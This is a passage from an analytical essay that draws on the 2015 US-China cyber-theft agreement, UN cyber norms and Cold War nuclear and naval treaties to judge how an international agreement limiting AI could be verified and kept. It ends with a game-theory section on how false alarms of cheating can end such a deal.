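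Porter also offers the best evidence that the agreement itself had some effect. His colleagues found that Chinese groups had been spying on Western genetic research companies, and that this dropped dramatically after September 2015, although genetic testing remained a priority in China's five-year plan. If Beijing had only been removing corrupt officers, it would have had no reason to stop spying in a field its plan prioritized. But the study was internal, Porter gives no figures from it, and more skilled hackers could have continued undetected. Most likely, reform and the threat of sanctions caused most of the fall, and the agreement then helped keep the numbers low for a year or two.

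### How the agreement wore out

In October 2017, nine months into Donald Trump's first term, the two governments reaffirmed the promise and said they intended to keep using the hotline, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). A month later, the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain.

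In 2018 CrowdStrike reported that Chinese state hacking was growing in pace and volume, and FireEye saw dormant groups become active again, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018). The update also describes charges brought that October against Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers over a campaign against 13 companies, mostly in aerospace, that lasted at least five years. The hackers were after the design of an airliner engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own. On 8 November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*.

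Joyce also said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since the agreement, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found less Chinese activity than before September 2015, most of it aimed at defence contractors and at technology firms that supply governments and companies. So American officials accused China of breaking the rule while agreeing that it was hacking less. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, argues that the number of attacks was the wrong measure and that the damage to the American economy mattered more.

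Independent analysts disagreed as well. The Australian study concluded in September 2018 that China was breaching, or probably breaching, its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia. Five months earlier, CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) had found fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly violated the text of the American agreement. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement might have encouraged Beijing to distance itself from its hackers.

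Relations between the two countries had also changed. In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation into China's treatment of American technology. In July and August 2018 it imposed tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, and in September it added tariffs on another $200 billion. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) cites some experts who said the trade war and the hacking were related. The tariffs cannot have started the resurgence, because Joyce dated it to 2017 and some security firms had noticed it earlier. The Trade Representative's office had a reason to emphasise the hacking, because it was using hacking to justify the tariffs.

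Segal and Laskai offer two explanations, and both could be true. Beijing may never have meant to stop stealing, only to stop getting caught, and may have used the quiet years to hand the work to better hackers. Or it may have decided it had little left to gain by honouring the agreement. It had signed to avoid economic punishment, and Washington was now punishing it anyway, over a much longer list of complaints. In Telser's terms, Beijing had largely lost the future benefits that gave it a reason not to cheat. An AI rulebook that depended on a single threat would have the same weakness. If China agreed to limits on AI to avoid tighter chip controls, and Washington then tightened those controls because of a dispute over Taiwan, China would have less reason to keep to the limits.

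### The United Nations norms

Two months before Obama and Xi met, a group of government experts at the United Nations recommended 11 voluntary, non-binding norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One says that states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates their obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public (quoted by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, 2019). The United States had pushed for this norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report in the same document as their promise on theft, and the General Assembly later called on all states to be guided by the report.

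No company or UN body has published a count of violations of this norm comparable to FireEye's study. The public record since then consists of accusations. In February 2024 American security agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They said the group had been inside some of these networks for at least five years and wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China says the United States invented Volt Typhoon to discredit it. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

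Even if the American account is correct, Volt Typhoon may not have broken the norm. The norm covers damage and disruption, and an intruder who waits inside a water company's network has not yet caused either. The Salt Typhoon break-ins at American telephone companies were espionage, which the norm doesn't forbid. Other cases are harder to classify. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says Russian government hackers got into dozens of American energy firms in 2017, including the networks that run their equipment. It lists three possible aims: gathering intelligence, preparing to disrupt the firms, and collecting trade secrets for Russian companies.

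Nobody has used this access to black out an American city, but the norm may deserve little credit for that. A state that has spent years gaining access has good reason to save it for a war, whatever it has promised. States may also hold back because they fear retaliation. The norm may have made some officials more cautious, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of these other motives.

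States at war seem to pay little attention to earlier agreements on cyber operations. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of launching more than 100 cyberattacks a day on Iranian infrastructure during their military campaign in February, including attacks on banks, telephone networks and fuel distribution. His statement appears in an automatic transcript of the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The UN has no inspectors who could check his figure.

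According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, states agreed on 11 July 2025, after four years of work, to create the Global Mechanism as a permanent forum for these discussions. They had previously used a series of temporary groups. The mechanism held its first organisational session in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that it inherited its predecessor's many disagreements and that Russia immediately disputed how the chair had been nominated. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July. Even under a binding rule, Iran and the United States would have no agreed way to settle what happened in February.

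The mechanism's procedures also make it hard for companies to present the kind of evidence that FireEye supplied. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, companies may attend and speak in a "strictly consultative" role, and their contributions must be apolitical. If one state objects to a company, that company can take part only if the members later admit it by consensus. A firm that had just blamed a member state for an attack on a hospital could expect an objection.

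### What made the 2015 rule checkable

The promise on commercial theft was much easier to check than the infrastructure norm, mainly because the evidence was on the victims' own computers. American companies could look for intruders without sending anyone to China, which avoided the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The theft had also been so common, at about 60 active compromises a month to start with, that an observer could miss many of them and still see the trend. Frequent theft also made the culprits easier to recognise. Porter explains that groups reuse tools, servers and people from one victim to the next, which creates patterns that a single break-in would not show. If the same group goes after legislatures in Southeast Asia, Chinese dissidents in California and secret American government files, few sponsors other than Beijing are plausible. Observers would have no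 such series of incidents to study if a rule banned something that might happen only once, such as an attack that blacks out a country.

Security companies could publish what they found, whereas an intelligence agency that does so may reveal how it knows. In June 2016 a senior American official told Fortune (2016) that FireEye's study would contribute to the government's own unfinished assessment of China. Porter argues that the public evidence of a decline also protected the agreement in the United States, because a few ambiguous incidents could otherwise have dominated American politics. He had an interest in saying so, since his company sold this kind of intelligence, but the argument fits the autumn of 2015, when the agreement had to survive CrowdStrike's accusations before anyone had published evidence of a trend.

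These companies cannot easily tell why a hacker took something. FireEye often saw groups steal material, such as navigation technology, that was as useful to a manufacturer as to an army. Between October 2015 and February 2016, one group prepared to copy files from a European consulting company about technology used in American military projects. Copying them would be permitted espionage if the files went to the Chinese army but a violation if they went to a Chinese exporter, and FireEye could not tell where they would go. A ban on breaking into certain kinds of company for any purpose would be far easier to check, but neither government has been willing to give up that much spying.

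The companies can also reassure one side more easily than both. FireEye and CrowdStrike were American firms reporting on China, and their findings could persuade Congress that Beijing was complying but could hardly persuade Beijing that the NSA was. Chinese firms could publish counts of American break-ins, but each government would probably believe its own country's firms. Porter wants private companies to inform governments and let governments make any accusations, partly because states weigh many other interests before declaring a violation.

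Attribution may also be getting harder. Experts cited by the Trade Representative's office said that by 2018 Chinese state hackers were switching to generic tools that left few unique traces. Anyone can now download ARTEX, the AI hacking tool, so a Chinese espionage group and a teenager could leave similar evidence. A sudden rise in attacks could then come from criminals with better software, and a count like FireEye's would wrongly implicate a government.

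The main advantage of the 2015 promise was that the victim would have evidence of a violation. A rule against stealing AI models or sabotaging data centres would share that advantage, but a cap on training would not, because a forbidden training run in Guizhou would leave no trace on computers in California.

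## How did nuclear and naval agreements survive crises and cheating?

A government that breaks a nuclear agreement usually does so on its own territory, as would a government that broke a cap on AI training. Still, from 1963 onwards the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of agreements on nuclear weapons and naval conduct. Several lasted for decades, through crises and accusations of cheating on both sides. Others failed, or stayed in force while one party secretly ignored them.

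### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere. An earlier American version, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

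The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have opened its territory to inspectors, exposing its secret bomb project, in return for what the essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls a "pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later. The two sides haggled until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. But the order of the steps was probably as large an obstacle, because every step except the last favoured the United States.

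An AI agreement that sent inspectors into Chinese data centres before it limited American ones would meet the same objection. *AI 2027* avoids the problem by having both countries replace their chips at the same pace.

Although the plan failed, governments do sometimes take bold ideas seriously. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the efforts to control nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, and they led to an American policy but no agreement.

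### Three inspections or seven

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the hotline. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think they were attacking Egypt.

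Johnson was explaining something the Soviet navy could watch for itself. A denial sent over the AI incident channel would be much harder to check.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted to ban nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy.

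An invented example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that one of ten suspicious tremors in a year is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits would catch the test 30 percent of the time, and seven would catch it 70 percent of the time. If a state gains 5 by cheating and loses 10 if exposed, as in the earlier example, seven visits would deter it but three would not. If better seismographs cut the number of suspicious tremors to five, three visits would catch the test 60 percent of the time, which would be enough to deter cheating.

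Neither government derived its number this way. Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a ban could always point to cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was uncertain whether anyone could dig a big enough cavity unnoticed. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be.

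The two governments settled the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could usually detect from abroad, so it needed no inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

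The treaty also survived breaches. It forbade underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, but some tests did so anyway. In January 1965 debris from a Soviet test drifted as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet Union said that the explosion had been underground and the leak insignificant, and the Americans eventually let the matter drop. Neither government wanted to return to testing in the open air, and a leak gave the testing country no military advantage. An accidental breach of an AI cap would be harder to overlook, because the company responsible might end up with a more capable model.

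An international Group of Scientific Experts kept working on the problem that the diplomats had left out. Over two decades, it developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley sees this as good evidence that rivals can test monitoring together before they agree on limits, but warns that AI is developing too fast to allow twenty years for this work.

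### Rules for captains

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and flew low over each other's decks, and any of these encounters could have started a fight. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of ships in formation and to signal their intentions, and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The navies sent complaints through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

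The agreement survived several tense periods, including the war scares of the early 1980s. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement did not cover whether American ships had the right to sail there. The two governments negotiated that question separately and published a joint interpretation of the law in September 1989.

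The navies had good reasons to keep these rules. A collision could kill sailors on both ships, and the agreement did not limit how many ships a navy could build or where it could send them. The annual meetings were also private, so an admiral could admit a mistake without it becoming public. States could have similar reasons to keep an agreement that barred their hackers from, for example, the systems that warn of missile attacks.

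But a captain could identify the other ship by the name on its stern, while network defenders often cannot tell who sent an intruder. An annual meeting on cyber incidents could therefore spend all its time trying to establish who was responsible.

China's record is less encouraging. In 1998 it signed a looser agreement with the United States on consultations about safety at sea. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew made an emergency landing, and China held them for eleven days while the two governments argued over who was at fault. The 1998 agreement provided for meetings but had few rules about how close pilots could fly, so neither government could cite much in it to support its case.

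### A committee and a radar

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, ended in 1972 with two agreements. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against those missiles so that neither side could expect to attack first and block the retaliation. Each country would use its own satellites and sensors to check on the other, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. The two countries also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met privately to settle questions about compliance.

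In its first years the commission settled several disputes. In 1973 American satellites spotted what looked like extra missile silos. Soviet officials said they were underground launch-control posts, and later evidence satisfied the Americans. The Soviets complained that the Americans had put shelters over silos while working on them, which hid the silos from satellites, and the Americans eventually changed the shelters. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted they were behind schedule in dismantling some old launchers and agreed on a date to finish.

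In each case the accused government could easily end the dispute by changing or explaining a building, and the other side could check the result by satellite.

The commission had much less success with a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites detected in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could also help direct a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the border and pointed across Soviet territory. The Soviets said they had built it to track objects in space. The Americans did not believe them, and neither side changed its position in years of meetings.

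Moscow let American congressmen and experts visit the unfinished radar in September 1987, but it did not admit the violation until October 1989. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations, and Washington had said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviets corrected the violation. Discussion kept the dispute from getting worse, but a change of leader and the prospect of a treaty resolved it.

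The United States could wait without much risk because the radar took years to build and would have been of limited use without a large system of interceptors, which satellites could also have seen. American officials could point out the violation in public without revealing much about their satellites. Many of the same officials wanted to leave the treaty to develop President Reagan's missile defences, yet the United States stayed in it for thirteen years after the Soviet admission.

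### The violation nobody could prove

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year as SALT I, banned countries from developing or keeping biological weapons. It had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Washington asked for an explanation the following year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Americans suspected the truth but could not visit the city. A senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged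 it in 1992.

The anthrax outbreak could have been the convention's equivalent of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but an outbreak is easier to explain away than a radar because disease has many possible causes. The convention stayed in force throughout, which shows that an agreement can last for decades without achieving its purpose. When few violations have been proven, it may mean only that nobody could prove them.

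Verification was hard to add to the Biological Weapons Convention later. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the factory around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. Talks on an inspection system also ran into disputes over export controls and defensive research, and they failed in 2001. AI models likewise have both civilian and military uses and may contain commercial secrets, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put both technologies in their "dead zone". The Soviet case also shows that a promise without verification can help a cheat, because the other side relaxes. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so Soviet planners could expect little competition.

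### Sabotage and inspections in Iran

Iran is the closest precedent for what an AI agreement might face, because other states sabotaged its nuclear programme with cyberattacks while international inspectors were monitoring it. Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Power stations typically need uranium with about 4 percent of that isotope, and bombs need about 90 percent.

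Stuxnet attacked the controllers of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while showing operators normal readings. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially confirmed this. Outside analysts, relying heavily on counts in IAEA reports, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran had accepted the inspections to show compliance, but its enemies could also use them to judge how well the sabotage had worked.

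After Iran learned about Stuxnet in 2010, it stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, let the inspectors remain, and soon produced enriched uranium faster than before. In 2012 the head of its atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA of harbouring saboteurs, after explosions cut power lines to two enrichment plants. Around the same time, hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of American banks with traffic and blocked customers from their accounts. American and Iranian officials still met secretly in Oman in 2012, and in July 2015 Iran and six world powers reached an agreement that limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

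States can thus negotiate serious limits while attacking each other's computers. This was easier with Iran because Stuxnet killed nobody and its makers did not officially boast about it, so Iranian leaders could absorb the damage without public humiliation. The sanctions were also hurting Iran far more than the broken centrifuges had. Sabotage may have added to the pressure for a deal, but it delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps a year at most, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the sanctions with the available evidence.

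The deal also survived small breaches. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice went slightly over the limit, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. In March that year American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks on the banks, and neither government left the agreement in response.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* explains that Iran began expanding its programme in 2019 in response to the withdrawal and to Israeli attacks on its scientists and facilities. Iran reduced its cooperation with the inspectors but continued to allow basic monitoring.

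Sabotage had a different effect in 2021 than in 2010. An explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, closer to weapons grade than ever. Two months later an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj and IAEA cameras inside it. Iran suggested that the saboteurs had exploited the cameras, a claim the agency dismissed, and refused to let inspectors install new ones until December. Iran had hoped to gain something by cooperating in 2010, but by 2021 it had lost most of the economic benefits of the deal, and each attack gave Iranian hardliners a reason to cooperate a little less.

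International criticism had a similar effect. After the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined.

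Iran stopped all verification in response to the bombing, and later readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. Fifteen years of sabotage had not led Iran to stop all verification. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

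By then Iran had told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the IAEA said it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

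The attacks delayed Iran's programme by destroying or badly damaging its other enrichment plants, but foreign governments now know much less about what remains. Anyone who attacked a rival's data centres to enforce an AI agreement would face the same trade-off between delaying a programme and being able to monitor it, and copies of a model are easier to hide than uranium.

Iran still formally belongs to the treaty. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that Iran's foreign minister reaffirmed its membership on 1 November 2026, while a former foreign minister claimed that all 290 members of parliament would vote to leave if the supreme leader agreed. According to the German broadcaster DW, Iran might threaten to leave without doing so because a member must give three months' notice, which would give Israel and the United States time to decide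 whether Iran was going for a bomb. Membership also helps Iran obtain civilian nuclear technology, even while it withholds the inspections.

Unlike Iran, most members of the treaty have never tried to build a bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to estimate how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. Countries with no interest in a bomb are the most likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. They therefore adjusted statistically for how inclined each government was to join treaties, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Few countries have ever pursued them, so a handful of cases strongly influence the result. The result is also an average across mostly small and middling powers, so it is weak evidence of how two leading powers would treat a limit on each other.

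### After the treaties ended

Most major nuclear treaties let a party withdraw if it gives notice and says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty so that it could build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. No crisis followed, and Russia signed a new treaty with the United States on reducing warheads before the notice ran out. But that treaty had fewer monitoring provisions than START I (1991), as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes. Russia also abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based long-range missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons and said they were a response to American missile defences.

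An unresolved accusation of cheating ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 under close inspection. Inspections stopped in 2001, when everyone believed the missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations, and with no inspectors left, neither side could settle the matter. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a type of missile the treaty had banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, then dropped that promise in August 2025.

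The United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia of a violation. For some of that time it hoped to bring Russia back into compliance, but it also had a new reason to leave, because China had never joined and had built large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned. A violation is more likely to end a treaty when the injured party already finds the limits inconvenient. The Krasnoyarsk radar was also a clear violation, but in 1989 both governments wanted more arms control.

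New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the Covid-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and that the two countries never restarted them. In early 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's limits.

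He seems to have kept that promise, or nearly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites American reports that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale, though it may have gone over the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The limits therefore largely held for three years after the monitoring arrangements broke down. Both militaries had planned their forces around them, and satellites could still observe most of what mattered. American intelligence agencies reached their judgement about the possible small excess without inspectors.

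New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not take up the offer.

Nobody can yet say how fast the U.S. and Russian arsenals will grow. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as its missiles and aircraft can carry, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take years. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States could, according to the Arms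 Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

Diplomacy has lagged, though on the day the treaty expired the two militaries agreed to restore a high-level dialogue they had suspended in 2021. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 and have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

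The end of New START also shows that it can be hard to keep arms control separate from other disputes. The superpowers largely managed this during the Cold War, though the US Senate never approved the second SALT treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, now says Moscow will not discuss arms control separately from the rest of its relations with Washington. China took a similar view when it suspended nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement with China would probably have to survive disputes over Taiwan and chips without the separation that helped protect Cold War treaties.

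### Where the comparison with AI fails

The table lists what most helped or harmed each agreement, and whether an AI agreement could expect the same.

| Agreement | What mattered most | Would it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | The leader would have disarmed last | Yes, unless both sides move in step |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Outsiders could detect the banned tests | For very large data centres, perhaps; for models, no |
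| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Both navies feared collisions and could identify each other | The fear might, the identification would not |
| ABM Treaty (1972 to 2002) | Violations were slow and visible, and officials could discuss them privately | The committee would; the slowness would not |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nobody could inspect | Yes, for any rule about what a model can do |
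| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran cooperated while it expected relief from sanctions | Yes |
| INF Treaty (1987 to 2019) | Inspections ended, then a dispute arose that nobody could settle | Yes |
| New START (2011 to 2026) | The limits matched what both militaries had planned | Unlikely while companies plan to grow quickly |

The comparison works best for compute. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a building that satellites can find, so Daley considers compute reasonable to monitor for now. The comparison is much weaker once training is over. Inspectors could watch and count the intermediate-range missiles as the superpowers destroyed them, but a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

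Private ownership would also make an AI agreement harder to carry out. The Soviet and American militaries controlled the missiles that their governments had promised to limit. In AI, as Daley points out, laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would do much of the work of carrying out an agreement, and each has its own secrets and incentives. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that American companies are well placed to resist security measures that make them less efficient if they aren't convinced the measures are needed. A president could promise Beijing a limit in good faith and then face two years of litigation over it. The Cold War has no good parallel, though chemical companies did help carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

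AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. A limit of 1,550 warheads meant roughly the same thing in 2026 as in 2011, because the destructive power of a warhead had hardly changed. A compute cap becomes less restrictive as developers learn to do more with the same chips. If, hypothetically, their methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years the cap would allow a model that would originally have needed 32 times as much compute. Models can also gain abilities after training if they are given more computing time for each problem. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly, and every revision would reopen the original bargain when one side was ahead.

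Nuclear negotiators also had the advantage that the world had seen what the weapon did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before Baruch gave his speech. The BlueDot compilation notes that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them. The Mythos model frightened officials in 2026 mostly because of what it could do, not because of anything it had done. Still, Hiroshima did not produce an agreement on control, and the first real limits came only after the Cuban missile crisis.

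Daley's most serious doubt concerns the balance between the parties. Some strategic nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, even if one gained a small advantage. The United States could spend six years disputing a radar in Siberia because the delay would not let the Soviet Union win the Cold War. A government that believed its rival was months away from a lasting lead in AI would be much less willing to wait for a committee to resolve a dispute.

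## Why can an agreement fail when both sides are keeping it?

An agreement can collapse even if neither side has cheated. Suppose the United States mistakes a criminal break-in for Chinese cheating and retaliates as it had threatened to. China, which has done nothing, sees an unprovoked American violation and retaliates in turn. The threat of retaliation that had deterred both sides from cheating has then led to the agreement's collapse. How soon this would happen depends mostly on how common false alarms are and how many of them the two governments tolerate.

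### Restraint month after month

In the one-round game described earlier, each state got 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced, while a lone racer got 5 and its rival got 0. Each did better by racing. The result can change if they play the same game every month and each sees what the other did. Suppose each follows a strategy called a grim trigger, holding back until the other races and then racing forever.

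Whether the threat works depends on w, the weight a state gives to next month compared with this month. A government has a low w if it is impatient or doubts that the game will still be going next month. Keeping the deal brings 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in each later month, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

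For restraint to last, each government therefore has to value next month at least half as much as this one. A government that expects the contest to last for years would easily meet that condition. But racing from the start is also stable, because neither side gains by holding back alone, so the calculation shows only that restraint can last.

### When the alarm is false

The calculation assumes that neither state ever sees cheating that did not happen. If 5 percent of months bring a false alarm and a single alarm ends the deal, a deal between two states that comply perfectly lasts 20 months on average. If the deal ends only after alarms in two consecutive months, it lasts (1 + p)/p² months on average, where p is the chance of an alarm in any month.

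| Chance of a false alarm each month | One alarm ends the deal | Two in a row end the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 months | 420 months |
| 20 percent | 5 months | 30 months |

Waiting for a second alarm makes the deal last 21 times as long when false alarms are rare, but only six times as long when they are common, so waiting can't replace better evidence.

The figure of 420 months, or 35 years, also depends on alarms being independent from month to month. Real incidents come in clusters, because a criminal group that breaks into laboratories in March will probably still be doing it in April. If an alarm raised the chance of another alarm the next month from 5 to 50 percent, the agreement's average life would fall from 420 months to 42.

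Governments cannot avoid this problem by promising to ignore mistakes. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem in cartels. Members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls if a member secretly sells too much, but also if customers buy less. In the model, a low enough price starts a price war, and after a fixed period the members return to their agreement. Nobody cheats, and every member can work out that nobody has, but they still have to fight the price war because cheating would become profitable if they called it off whenever bad luck seemed the more likely explanation.

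### What patience costs

Waiting for a second alarm also gives a real cheat more time. If cheating sets off an alarm in 60 percent of the months in which it happens, a state that cheats every month can cheat for about 1.7 months on average before the deal ends under the one-alarm rule, and about 4.4 months under the two-alarm rule.

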